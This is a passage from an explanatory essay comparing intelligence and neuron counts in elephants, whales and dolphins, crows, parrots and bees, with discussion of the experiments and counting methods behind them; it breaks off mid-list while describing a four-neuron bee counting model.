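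The neuron count comes from an African elephant, but most of the well-known experiments on elephant intelligence used Asian elephants, which may have more neurons. Shah and colleagues found that female Asian elephants have brains about 20% heavier than those of female African elephants (5,346 grams against 4,417), although their bodies are smaller. Scans also showed about 15% more grey matter in Asian elephants. The researchers didn't count neurons, but if Asian elephants' neurons are packed as densely as African elephants', they would have roughly 6.5 billion in the cortex. The estimate is rough partly because the scans included some grey matter from outside the cortex.

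### Why so many neurons in the cerebellum?

In other mammals, the cerebellum and cortex gain neurons together, which suggests that they work as a pair. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reason that if the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons worked with the cortex, the cortex should have grown too. They therefore think the extra neurons process signals that reach the cerebellum from elsewhere, such as the brainstem. Those signals could come from the trunk or from infrasound, the long-distance elephant calls that are too low for people to hear.

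They consider the trunk more likely. It has no bones or joints, so it can bend anywhere, and the elephant has to control all this movement while interpreting what the sensitive tip touches. Their case against infrasound is indirect. Some researchers had linked large cerebella to unusual ways of using sound, as in bats that navigate by echoes, but these bats' cerebellum looks large only because their cortex is small. This weakens the general link between sound and the cerebellum but doesn't rule out infrasound in elephants.

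Comparing African and Asian elephants adds some support for the trunk explanation. African elephants have two finger-like tips on their trunks and often pinch objects between them, while Asian elephants have one and tend to wrap the trunk around things. Shah and colleagues note that the African species has about 14% more neurons in each of two brainstem centres, one that controls the trunk's muscles and one that receives sensations from the trunk. The African elephant's cerebellum is also a larger share of its brain, 22.3% against 19.1%.

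That last difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cerebellum weighs about 980 grams in both species. Its share is smaller in Asian elephants only because the rest of their brain is larger. The trunk is still the best explanation, but both teams present it as speculation. To test it, researchers would need to trace which nerve fibres reach the elephant's cerebellum and where they come from.

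### What elephants do in experiments

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues cite estimates of about 8 billion cortical neurons for chimpanzees, about 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and between 1 and 3 billion for macaques and baboons. If the number of cortical neurons determines ability, elephants should do a little worse than the great apes and better than monkeys. The experiments roughly fit this prediction, but they involve very few animals.

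Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, gave the mirror test to three adult females at the Bronx Zoo. An earlier test using a small mirror out of the elephants' reach had failed, so the researchers built one almost two and a half metres square that the animals could touch. All three tried unusual movements in front of it, and one used her trunk to pull her ear towards the glass. The researchers then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible cross on the other, in case the elephants noticed the paint by its smell or feel.

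One of them, Happy, touched her head on or near the visible cross 12 times while at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it, and never touched the invisible one. The other two ignored both marks, and Happy ignored them when the researchers repeated the test. The researchers note that in some studies fewer than half of chimpanzees pass, and that elephants, which throw mud over themselves, may not care about a spot of paint.

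The experiment also lacked a useful control. Ideally the researchers would have put the visible cross on Happy while the mirror was covered, but the zoo couldn't separate her from her companion, who might have investigated the cross. *Simian Selves* reports that Gordon Gallup, the psychologist who devised the mirror test, accepts that great apes recognise themselves but is unconvinced by the reports for other animals.

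*Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success* (Dale and Plotnik, 2017) describes a test that doesn't depend on an interest in mirrors. An elephant stood on a mat and had to hand the experimenter a stick tied to the mat, so it had to step off first. The elephants stepped off significantly more often than in control trials where they didn't need to. This is evidence that they took account of their own bodies as obstacles, which is a narrower ability than recognising oneself.

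The clearest results come from a test of cooperation. In *Elephants know when they need a helping trunk in a cooperative task*, Plotnik, Lair and colleagues (2011) tested 12 Asian elephants in six pairs at a centre in Thailand. They threaded a single rope around a sliding table with food on it. The table moved towards the elephants only if both pulled their ends at once. If one pulled alone, the rope slid out and neither got any food.

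The researchers released one elephant of each pair before the other, first by 5 seconds and later by up to 45. The six elephants released first waited for their partners in 88% to 97% of trials. In a further test, the partner arrived but could not reach its end of the rope. Of the five elephants with data on pulling, four pulled significantly less in this test than when the partner could help. One young elephant found her own method, which was to hold her end of the rope in place with a foot and let her partner do all the pulling.

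These elephants had trained with gradually longer delays, so they may have learned a rule such as "pull when the other elephant is pulling" without understanding why it worked. With waits longer than any in training, they succeeded in 70% of trials on the first day and 98% on the second, so they still had to learn, but they did so quickly. In similar training, the elephants made between 3 and 12 errors each and chimpanzees between 0 and 28. Plotnik and colleagues conclude that elephants learn the important features of the task about as fast as apes do, but admit that it is hard to separate learning from understanding.

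*Cooperating elephants mitigate competition until the stakes get too high* reports that researchers have also given versions of the rope task to ravens, otters, wolves and people. The elephants' success therefore doesn't by itself show that cooperating takes a large brain.

Tests of tool use can easily underestimate an animal. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) hung fruit out of reach of three Asian elephants at the National Zoo in Washington and gave them bamboo sticks. None used a stick to get the food. Two of them also had a metal tub they could have pushed under the fruit and stood on, but they never did in 28 sessions.

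The third, a seven-year-old male called Kandula, had a large plastic cube. In his seventh session he rolled it under the fruit, stood on it with his front feet and reached the branch. The next day he did this repeatedly and also used the cube to reach blossoms on another tree. When the researchers took the cube away, he used a tractor tyre, and later a ball.

The researchers call this insight because Kandula found the solution suddenly, without visible trial and error. But parts of it were familiar. He had played with the cube before, keepers had taught him to stand on a tub, and in the first session he had briefly stood on the cube away from the food. The new step was combining these actions to get something he wanted, which he then also did with new objects.

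Foerder and colleagues think elephants fail to reach food with sticks because an elephant finds food by smelling and touching with the tip of its trunk, and gripping a stick curls the tip out of the way. If they are right, earlier researchers gave elephants a problem suited to hands and mistook their failure for a lack of intelligence.

Elephants may also call one another by something like names, which nobody has shown in apes. Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues (2024), in *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*, used machine learning to analyse 469 rumbles between wild elephants in Kenya. Their program identified the right addressee from the sound alone for 27.5% of the calls, significantly better than chance, as Cosmos' *Hello* reports. The researchers also played recordings to elephants, which responded differently to calls originally addressed to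 them.

Dolphins address one another by copying the other animal's signature whistle, but the elephants don't seem to be imitating anyone, according to Scientific American. If the calls are names, elephants use arbitrary labels for individuals, as people do. But the program was wrong about most calls, perhaps because elephants use names in only some of them. Nobody has yet identified a sound as a particular elephant's name.

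The experiments suggest that elephants perform roughly as well as chimpanzees on some tasks, but give no reason to think they understand as much as people do. This fits the counts of cortical neurons. But in each of two of the main experiments only one of three elephants succeeded, and results from so few animals would also fit many other measures.

### Are cortical neurons what matters?

If the neurons that count are those in the cortex, an elephant has about a third of our relevant processing power. The argument from large brains then fails for elephants, because their larger brains don't give them more relevant processing power than we have. It is also no surprise, then, that they understand less than we do. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues consider the number of neurons in the human cortex the simplest explanation, on current data, of our unusual abilities.

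This assumes that an elephant's neuron does about as much computing as a person's. If each did three times as much, the two cortices would be equal. That is conceivable, since each elephant neuron has six times as much tissue to itself and may have more branches and synapses. If computing were proportional to the amount of tissue, as Moravec assumed, the elephant's cortex would do twice as much computing as ours instead of a third as much. Other researchers have suggested that elephants' long axons slow their thinking. Nobody has measured how much computing a cortical neuron does in either species, so the elephant's disadvantage is less certain than the neuron counts.

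The cerebellum is another difficulty because it does more than coordinate movement. It exchanges signals with the whole cortex, including prefrontal areas important for planning, and in primates the parts of the cerebellum connected to those areas have grown along with them. If even a tenth of the elephant's cerebellar neurons helped with tasks like planning, they would number 25 billion, more than all the neurons in a human cortex. But people have about 69 billion cerebellar neurons, and we would have to count some of those too. Most neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which are tiny and have only a few inputs each, so it makes little sense to count each one as equal to a much larger cortical neuron.

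The preferred measure also changed after the elephant count, which is worrying. Before the count, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that ability follows the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. By that measure, elephants rank above us, with 256 billion neurons to our 85 billion. After the count, the team concluded that our superior abilities are associated with the number of neurons in the cortex alone. Researchers had already moved from brain weight to the encephalization quotient and then to neuron counts, partly because the earlier measures gave rankings that looked wrong. Anyone who keeps changing the measure until humans rank first will eventually find one that puts them there, whether or not it is the real cause of our abilities.

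In the team's defence, Herculano-Houzel had predicted years earlier that an elephant's cortex would have far fewer neurons than ours, although brain weight would have suggested the opposite, and the count proved her right. But this confirms her theory of how neurons are packed into different kinds of brains, not that cortical neurons produce understanding. To test that fairly, researchers would have to choose the measure first and then see how well it predicts the performance of many species on the same task. They could use a test that has already been given to 36 species, including elephants.

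Even if the reply is right, it partly supports the view that organisation matters more than power. On this account, 250 billion neurons add little to an elephant's understanding because they are in the wrong part of the brain and connected for a different job. But the comparison with computers is weaker here, because an elephant can't switch the neurons that guide its trunk to solving problems, whereas a computer's owner can run a different program on the same processors.

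## Whales and dolphins: the largest brains and a disputed neuron count

Whales are the hardest case for the theory that understanding depends on the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex. Elephants fit the theory because nearly all of their extra neurons are in the cerebellum. But according to published counts, pilot whales and killer whales have more than twice as many cortical neurons as people. If those counts are right, either these animals understand far more than anyone has shown, or the theory is wrong. Herculano-Houzel's own predictions for the same animals are about a tenth of those counts.

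### A large, folded cortex

Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, put a sperm whale's brain at about 10 kilograms, rather than the usual 8. The brains of the ten long-finned pilot whales they studied averaged about 3,600 grams. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, report 6,215 grams for a killer whale and 1,559 for a bottlenose dolphin, whose brain is only slightly heavier than a person's. Despite their names, killer whales and pilot whales are dolphins.

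Biologists often describe the whale cortex as thin, wide and sparsely packed with neurons. It is certainly wide. Whales have the most folded brains of any mammals, and the folding fits a very large sheet of cortex into the skull. The thickness varies more. *The primary visual cortex of Cetartiodactyls* describes a thin cortex in the pilot whale, but Eriksen and Pakkenberg (2007), in *Total neocortical cell number in the mysticete brain*, found that the minke whale's cortex was as thick as ours.

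The layers and areas of the cortex are also arranged differently in whales. Layer IV, which in primates receives most of the signals from the senses, is missing or barely present. The outermost layer is thick and has very few neurons, while the layer beneath it is crowded with them. The areas for hearing and vision are directly next to each other, and the frontal region, which people rely on for planning, is small or absent. A whale and a person with the same number of cortical neurons might therefore have quite different abilities.

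The dispute is partly about how sparse the neurons are. Ridgway and colleagues found 16,270 neurons per cubic millimetre of grey matter in the killer whale, and a cubic millimetre weighs about a milligram. A later team found 2,367 per milligram in a minke whale. The figure for people is about 21,000.

### Counting neurons in slices

The high numbers come from counting cells in sampled slices. Mortensen and colleagues used modern stereology on pilot whales that islanders had killed in a Faroese hunt:

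1. Cut half of the brain into slabs one centimetre thick.
2. Lay a grid of points over each slab and count how many land on cortex. Each point stands for a known area, so the number of points, multiplied by that area and by the thickness of the slab, gives the volume of the cortex.
3. Take small bars of cortex at regular intervals from a random starting point, and cut one thin section from each.
4. Focus a microscope down through each section and count the neurons inside small imaginary boxes of known size.
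5. Divide the number of neurons by the total volume of the boxes, then multiply by the volume of the cortex.

The average volume was 1,209 cubic centimetres, with 30.9 million neurons per cubic centimetre, for a total of about 37 billion. The ten whales' counts ranged from 29 to 46 billion.

The researchers counted an average of 198 neurons per whale, and the boxes of tissue they examined from each whale would together fit inside a grain of sand. Each counted neuron therefore represented almost 190 million others.

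Ridgway and colleagues used an older procedure for the killer whale. In the mid-1980s, they counted neurons in samples from four places in one adult's cortex, using a formula to correct for double counting. Grey matter made up 44% of the brain, or about 2,640 cubic centimetres. At 16,270 neurons per cubic millimetre, that comes to 43 billion neurons, which agrees with the total of 43.1 billion that a blog post, *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage" in the Cerebral Cortex?* (2026), cites from their work.

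In this calculation, Ridgway and colleagues wrongly averaged the neuron densities of the six layers they had counted as if all were equally thick, although the outermost layer is thick and has only about 500 neurons per cubic millimetre. If that layer makes up 30% of the cortex, the crowded one beneath it makes up 10%, and the other four share the rest equally, the total falls to about 34 billion, still twice the human number.

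Herculano-Houzel's predictions start from hoofed mammals, the whales' closest relatives on land. In these animals the number of cortical neurons is roughly e^17.052 × M^0.6, where M is brain mass in grams, so a brain twice as heavy has only about 1.5 times as many cortical neurons.

| Species | Brain weight | Cortical neurons, from slices | Cortical neurons, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm whale | about 8,000 g | no count | 5.6 billion |
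| Killer whale | 6,215 g | 43 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | about 3,600 g | 37 billion | 3.5 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 12.8 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 1,559 g | about 10 billion | 2.1 billion |

(The dolphin's slice figure follows from Ridgway and colleagues' density and share of grey matter. The predictions apply the formula to the weights shown.)

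### Two counts for the minke whale

The minke whale is the only species in the table whose neurons researchers have also counted reliably with the isotropic fractionator, the method from the elephant study. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (September 2025), Avelino-de-Souza, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues studied the brain of a male killed by Icelandic whalers, which was removed within an hour of death. They found 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex, close to the prediction and a quarter of Eriksen and Pakkenberg's 12.8 billion. The cerebellum had another 54 billion.

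The 2025 team blames the higher figure on undersampling. Eriksen and Pakkenberg used 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 possible sections and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. The team estimates that this was less than one neuron per sampled location, in a cortex where neuron density varies by region.

This explanation is incomplete. Counting too few cells makes estimates less precise, but if the cells are sampled at random, some estimates should be too high and others too low. Mortensen and colleagues' estimates for all ten pilot whales were at least eight times what Herculano-Houzel's rule predicts. Patchiness doesn't explain the minke whale result either. Its grey matter would need an average of about 11,000 neurons per milligram to contain 12.8 billion, and the densest block that the 2025 team measured had 4,510. So at least one of the methods must have a systematic error.

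The error could be in identifying neurons. Mortensen and colleagues recognised them by their appearance, while the 2025 team used an antibody. If the antibody fails to mark many whale neurons, the new count is too low. The team replies that its method worked well for cells in the cortex other than neurons, since it found 133 billion of them, compared with Eriksen and Pakkenberg's 98 billion. But the new figure includes white matter, the tissue beneath the grey matter that consists mostly of axons. The team found 47 billion in the grey matter alone. If Eriksen and Pakkenberg counted only grey matter, as their laboratory did for pilot whales, the two counts of these other cells also differ, by a factor of two.

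Even so, the lower count for the minke whale is more likely to be right. The 2025 team processed every part of half a brain, and the result fits a pattern from dozens of other mammals. Ridgway and colleagues accept that elsewhere the two methods agree when researchers count enough cells. They also call one slice count "rather extreme". It gave the harbour porpoise 14.9 billion cortical neurons, nearly the human number, in a brain a third the size of a bottlenose dolphin's.

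### From minke whales to dolphins

Minke whales are filter feeders whose ancestors separated from those of the toothed whales, which include dolphins and sperm whales, about 30 million years ago. Ridgway and colleagues found signs that dolphins have more densely packed neurons than other toothed whales. The killer whale they studied had 44% more neurons per cubic millimetre than a Cuvier's beaked whale, although the killer whale's brain was three times as heavy and larger brains usually have lower densities. They used the same method for both, so an error in the method should affect the comparison less than it affects the totals.

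The killer whale also has so much grey matter that a moderate rise in neuron density would greatly increase its total. About 6,000 neurons per milligram would match the human total of 16 billion. Early counts in the fin whale, which has an even larger brain, found 6,500 to 7,000, and the 2025 team notes that such a density would still be within the normal range for its rule. So the rule predicts under 5 billion neurons for a killer whale but does not exclude 16 billion.

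One result conflicts with the prediction. For her 2018 dissertation, Avelino-de-Souza dissolved the cortex of a short-finned pilot whale and estimated that it had 11.8 billion neurons, about four times what the rule gives. Herculano-Houzel told the blogger who drew attention to this estimate that the brain had been in preservative for a very long time and its nuclei glowed by themselves, so the team couldn't tell what fraction belonged to neurons. That is a reasonable ground for setting the figure aside, but doing so leaves her prediction for toothed whales untested.

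She told the blogger that her group now has a better-preserved brain from a beluga, another toothed whale, for which the prediction is 2.7 billion neurons. A killer whale or pilot whale would be a better test, because both are dolphins and a beluga is not. The most convincing experiment would use both methods on one fresh brain. Researchers would dissolve one half and slice the other, count thousands of neurons in the slices instead of 200, and use the same marker to identify neurons in both halves. They could begin with the minke whale, because the 2025 team preserved the left half of its brain.

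Even an accurate count would not measure processing power. An earlier study found that the minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter branches and fewer of the tiny spines that receive signals than a giraffe's. Ridgway and colleagues warn that some of this difference may come from how well each brain was preserved.

### Did the brains grow to produce heat?

The neuroscientist Paul Manger, a co-author of the 2025 count, has argued since 2006 that whales evolved large brains mainly to keep the brain itself warm, not for thinking. Water draws heat from a body about 90 times faster than air at the same temperature, and whale brains grew at about the time the oceans cooled, more than 30 million years ago. If he is right, much of a whale's brain mass is irrelevant to how well it can think, so that mass can't support the argument from large brains.

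Manger, Patzke and colleagues looked for proteins that make cells release energy as heat (*Amplification of potential thermogenetic mechanisms in cetacean brains compared to artiodactyl brains*, 2021). One was present in all of the minke whale's cortical neurons, compared with about 35% of those in hoofed mammals. Related proteins were present in over a third of the glia (the brain's supporting cells) in the grey matter and more than half of those in the white matter.

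These proteins are evidence that whale brain cells can make extra heat today. They don't establish that the need for heat caused the brain to grow, since a brain that grew large for another reason could have acquired them later. The 2025 count weakened another part of the case. Manger had seen whales' many glia per neuron as a source of heat, but the count showed that any mammal with so few neurons per milligram would have about the same ratio.

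Marino and colleagues published their 2007 essay after headlines suggested that dolphins might be "flippin' idiots". They argued that whales' brains grew mainly because social life requires an animal to recognise others, keep track of their relationships and adjust to what they do. In a longer reply a year later, as Kieran Fox recounts in Inference (2020), 17 specialists found that Manger had used wrong water temperatures for several species and left out available data for others. When they repeated his analysis with corrected figures, they found no significant relationship between a species' relative brain size and the range of temperatures it lived in.

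That removes Manger's main statistical evidence, though not the later findings about proteins. The beaked whale is also hard for his theory to explain. It is about as large as a killer whale and dives for over an hour into deep, cold water, but its brain is a third the size of the killer whale's. However, it has roughly twice as many glia per neuron, and these heat-producing cells might compensate for its smaller brain.

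The evidence for the social explanation is also a correlation. Fox and two colleagues compared many species and found that those living in mid-sized groups had the largest brains for their bodies and the widest range of social behaviour. Solitary species, and those in huge anonymous groups, had smaller brains. This fits the social explanation, but large brains could equally have made complex social lives possible. Both explanations could also be true, because a brain can produce heat while it thinks. Patrick Hof, a neuroscientist who studies whale brains, co-wrote both Marino's 2007 essay and Manger's 2021 paper.

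### Traditions, hunting and clicks

Killer whales that share the same waters live in distinct groups, each with its own calls, diet and habits, and these differences last a long time. Biologists have watched new feeding methods appear in one or a few humpback whales and spread through the population. It is a good inference that the whales learn these methods from one another, because inheritance is too slow to explain a habit that spreads among living adults. It is much less certain whether any whale deliberately teaches another.

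The same caution applies to hunting. In Brazil, wild dolphins and fishermen catch fish together. Off Antarctica, killer whales swim side by side towards an ice floe so that their wave washes a seal into the water. Observers can film the coordination, but they can't tell from the film whether each whale understands what the others contribute or has only learned when to join in. Researchers could test this in elephants by keeping the rope out of the partner's reach, but a similar test would be hard to run on killer whales during a hunt.

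Sperm whales exchange short patterns of clicks known as codas. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues published an analysis of nearly 9,000 codas from the Caribbean. They found that the whales vary the rhythm and tempo, stretch or compress the timing, and sometimes add an extra click, combining these features into far more patterns than biologists had recognised. Gašper Beguš and colleagues have since reported that the clicks also differ in sound, in ways that resemble vowels. A system with many combinations could carry a lot of information, but birdsong can also be complicated without being a language, and nobody knows what the whales' combinations mean, or whether most of them mean anything.

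The best controlled evidence comes from captive bottlenose dolphins. Fox describes an experiment in which two dolphins that already obeyed a trainer's gestures watched the trainer on a screen instead. They followed the instructions almost perfectly after a single exposure. The researchers then removed more and more of the picture until only two white circles remained, moving as the trainer's hands would have moved, and the dolphins still responded correctly. They had never trained with circles, so they must have recognised the pattern of movement.

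Fox writes that no other animal, not even a chimpanzee, had managed this. He also says that dolphins and dogs are the only animals that understand human pointing without training, but other researchers have reported that African elephants do too. Captive dolphins spend years watching people's gestures for instructions, which is good practice for both tasks, so neither result is evidence that dolphins understand more than apes in general.

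Dolphins are also good imitators. In the 1960s the doctor John Lilly reported that they could copy the number and length of bursts of human speech. Copying sounds requires good hearing and vocal control, but not an understanding of what the sounds mean. Lilly went much further and claimed that dolphins had a language of their own. He gave LSD to the dolphins and himself in his attempts to communicate with them. The attempts failed, and later researchers have distanced themselves from him.

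Mortensen and colleagues mention further experiments in which dolphins recognised themselves in mirrors and chose the smaller of two quantities. They also point out that other mammals with fewer neurons show many of the same abilities, and that birds with much smaller brains use tools. Manger doubts that dolphins are special. His main example is a test in which an experimenter hides an object in a container and then moves the container out of sight. To find the object, the animal has to work out where it went. Children can usually pass this test by about age two, but according to Manger dolphins have not passed it.

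### Do whales understand no more than people?

Whales' lack of technology is weak evidence of how well an individual whale can think. People who doubt that whales are very intelligent often point out that they have almost no tools, no fire and no writing. But whales have no hands and can't light fires under water. Our own ancestors had brains about as large as ours, yet lived for most of their history without writing. What people achieve also depends on what earlier generations have passed on.

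Experiments are limited in a different way, because researchers nearly always set problems they can solve themselves. A dolphin that solves one has matched a person in that respect, but can't show that it understands more. Experimenters could look for problems that dolphins solve and people don't, perhaps using sound, but the dolphins might succeed only because they hear better. Failures are more informative. If dolphins fail a fair test of working out where a hidden object has gone, they understand less than a two-year-old about at least one thing.

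It is reasonable to conclude from several decades of experiments that bottlenose dolphins have no more understanding than people. There is no comparable evidence for pilot whales, killer whales or sperm whales. Mortensen and colleagues, who estimated that the pilot whale has 37 billion cortical neurons, describe its cognitive abilities as unknown.

A species would refute the theory that cortical neurons produce understanding if it had more of them than we do and demonstrably understood less. Among whales and dolphins, researchers have tested only the bottlenose dolphin at length, and even the counts from brain slices give it about 10 billion cortical neurons, fewer than a person has.

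## Crows, parrots and honeybees: much ability in very small brains

Small-brained animals might show that understanding needs only a little processing power. *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (Ruhr-Universität Bochum, 2022) reports that crows and parrots perform about as well as chimpanzees on tests of cognition, although their brains weigh 10 to 20 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs 400. *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) describes ravens that plan for the future, crows that count and use tools, and chickadees that keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds. Honeybees have far smaller brains, with about a million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

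### How birds fit so many neurons into so little space

In 2016 Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues used the isotropic fractionator to count the neurons of parrots and songbirds (which include crows). They found about twice as many as in primate brains of similar size (Chappell 2016, *Bird brains*). Primates themselves have more neurons than other mammals with brains of the same size.

Birds also have more of their neurons in the pallium, which may be where neurons matter most for understanding. The pallium is the part of the forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex and its counterpart in birds. Nearly all of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, but only 40% or less of a parrot's are, according to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* (Gutiérrez-Ibáñez, Iwaniuk and Wylie, 2018). *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* notes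 that parrots and corvids (the crow family) therefore have at least as many forebrain neurons as some primates with much larger brains.

Birds can do this because their neurons are small. Chappell suggests that flight favoured light brains, and that packing neurons densely may also speed up processing by shortening the connections between them. A chimpanzee's brain has about 25 times the volume of a raven's, so a signal has roughly three times as far to travel across it. But thin fibres carry signals more slowly than thick ones, which would offset some of this advantage.

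Neurons also need energy. A person's brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20 to 25% of its energy. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) estimated that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates. At that rate, a small bird would struggle to supply so many neurons with energy.

Bird neurons seem to use much less energy than mammal neurons. In *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022) injected pigeons with a radioactive form of glucose and tracked it with a scanner to measure how much glucose each gram of brain used. They then divided by the number of neurons per gram from the 2016 counts, Scientific American explains, and found that a pigeon's neuron uses about a third as much glucose as the average mammal's.

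Von Eugen and colleagues scanned only four awake pigeons and six anaesthetised ones, and any error in the neuron counts would carry over into their result. They expected the neurons to use less energy because they are small, but not this much less. Birds' higher body temperature may contribute, and other causes are unknown. A neuron that fires less often or has fewer synapses would also use less energy, so birds' neurons may use little energy partly because each does less computing.

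Even so, brain mass is clearly a poor measure of processing power. It probably overstates a whale's and understates a crow's. A crow's brain is light but has a great many neurons, so crows are not a clear case of understanding without much processing power. The human brain has about 61 million neurons per gram. At twice that density, a 20-gram parrot brain would have roughly 2.5 billion, about a thirty-fifth of the human total, but nobody claims that parrots understand as much as people do.

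Neuron counts can also mislead. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel used estimated neuron counts to argue that large dinosaurs such as *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared key mental features with monkeys and apes. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues reply in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) that neuron numbers rise with body mass in both birds and mammals, so a big animal can have a high count without being exceptionally clever. They add that some small-brained fish have various abilities comparable to those of large-brained mammals and birds.

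### Similar circuits, built from different cells

Most of the mammalian cortex has six layers of neurons, and birds have no structure that looks like this. A century ago, anatomists saw only clumps of neurons in the bird forebrain and concluded that much of what birds do is reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in one of these clumps, the dorsal ventricular ridge, and found circuits resembling those of the cortex. He inferred that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the ridge and the cortex grow from different parts of the pallium, so he thought they had evolved separately.

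Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 suggest that each was partly right. Fernando García-Moreno's team followed developing neurons in chickens, mice and geckos. The mature circuits looked much alike, but in birds and mammals they had formed in different regions, at different times and in a different order. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) compared the cells of the chicken pallium with those of mice and reptiles, and found that the similar circuits consist of different kinds of neurons. Some features do seem to come from the common ancestor. The neurons that damp down other neurons are similar in birds and mammals, and the third study found shared stretches of DNA that influence how these brain regions develop.

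The resemblance extends to the connections between areas. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, traced the fibres between two visual areas of the pigeon's pallium and found that they run in both directions, as they do between visual areas of the mammalian cortex.

If birds and mammals evolved similar circuits separately, such circuits are probably a good way to build an intelligent brain, which supports the view that organisation matters. But two of the 2025 teams found these circuits in chickens, which are not known for their intelligence. Something else must explain why crows do better, perhaps the number of neurons. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that complex cognition in birds may require. One is a large number of neurons in the areas that combine information. The others concern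 organisation: a region like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of the signalling chemical dopamine, and activity that can hold information in working memory.

### Reaching around a transparent wall

The best-known direct comparison of crows with apes is *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016). It uses a very simple task from an earlier study of 36 species. The experimenter puts food in the middle of an opaque tube, and the bird learns to reach it through either open end. The experimenter then swaps the tube for a transparent one, so the bird can see the food and has to resist pecking straight at it. Touching the front of the tube before going round to an end counts as a failure.

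Five ravens, ten jackdaws and ten New Caledonian crows each had ten trials. The apes' scores come from the earlier study.

| Species | Brain volume | Correct trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368 cm³ | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 cm³ | 100% |
| Orangutan | 377 cm³ | 99% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 cm³ | 97% |
| Bonobo | 341 cm³ | 95% |
| Gorilla | 490 cm³ | 94% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 cm³ | 92% |

The jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas, whose brains are 94 times as large. This skill clearly doesn't require a large brain, but it is basic. Kabadayi and colleagues call it motor self-regulation and distinguish it from the harder self-control needed to give up a small reward now for a larger one later. The test also can't separate the best performers. A raven and a chimpanzee that both score 100% might differ greatly on a harder test.

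Parrots have brains at least as large as those of crows, with similarly dense neurons, and do as well as crows and apes on various other tests. Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, therefore expected them to do well with the tube too. But their 38 parrots, from four species, were right on only 45% of trials, with species averages ranging from 33% for blue-headed macaws to 59% for great green macaws.

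Some of the failures may not have been failures of self-control. Parrots explore things with their beaks, and when the researchers counted only touches aimed at the food, the average rose to 57%. The birds also improved over the ten trials, so they may still have been learning how a transparent tube works. They had seen clear plastic panels every day for two months, but no task had required them to touch one, whereas the crows had handled transparent objects since they were young.

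These explanations may mean that the parrots' scores understate their ability, but they also make the test less reliable. If familiarity with clear plastic affects the scores, it may also have contributed to the crows' near-perfect results. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* reports that cats also match the apes, and that the size of the apparatus affects the results. The tube test is good evidence that crows can control an impulse, but a poor measure of their general intelligence.

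### What bumblebees can learn from one another

Bees are a more extreme case, because their brains really do have few neurons. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a puzzle box with sugar solution under a lid. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push the red tab that turned the lid.

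The researchers left closed boxes with three colonies that had never seen one opened. Two colonies had the boxes for 36 hours, spread over 12 days, and the third had them for 72 hours over 24 days. No bee opened a box. Training a bee to open one took about two days and worked only when the researchers put a temporary reward under the blue tab.

The researchers then paired 15 untrained bees with trained ones for 30 to 40 sessions, at most 13.3 hours in total. Five of the 15 learned to open the box without ever receiving a reward for the first step. The researchers write that, to their knowledge, no one had shown before that a non-human animal could learn from others something it could not work out alone. They admit that one bee in a million might work out how to open the box alone.

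They offer a much simpler explanation. Some trained bees pushed the blue tab, moved away and then pushed the red one. Others squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. All five bees that learned the task had followed squeezers, and none of the five paired with the other kind of demonstrator learned it. A bee following close behind a squeezer makes nearly the same movement and finds sugar at the end, so it may simply associate the movement with the reward. It wouldn't have to understand that the blue tab blocks the red one. Consistent with this, even trained bees often pushed the blocked red tab before trying the blue.

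*Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023) reports that some bees solved an earlier, one-step version of the box without a demonstrator. Bees can discover an action that is rewarded immediately, but they seem to need help when the first action brings no reward.

### Counting with four neurons

Counting looks more abstract than pushing tabs. Scarlett Howard and colleagues reported in 2018 that honeybees could learn to choose whichever display had fewer shapes. These bees then treated an empty display as less than a display with shapes. The researchers took this as evidence that bees have concepts of "less than", "greater than" and zero.

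Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, built a model that does the same task with four simulated neurons. It relies on how bees look at patterns, which is to fly over the shapes one at a time at a distance of a centimetre or two. At any moment the bee sees only a small patch, as if through a moving spotlight. The four neurons work as follows:

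1. The first responds whenever the patch becomes lighter or darker, as it does when the bee passes over a shape.
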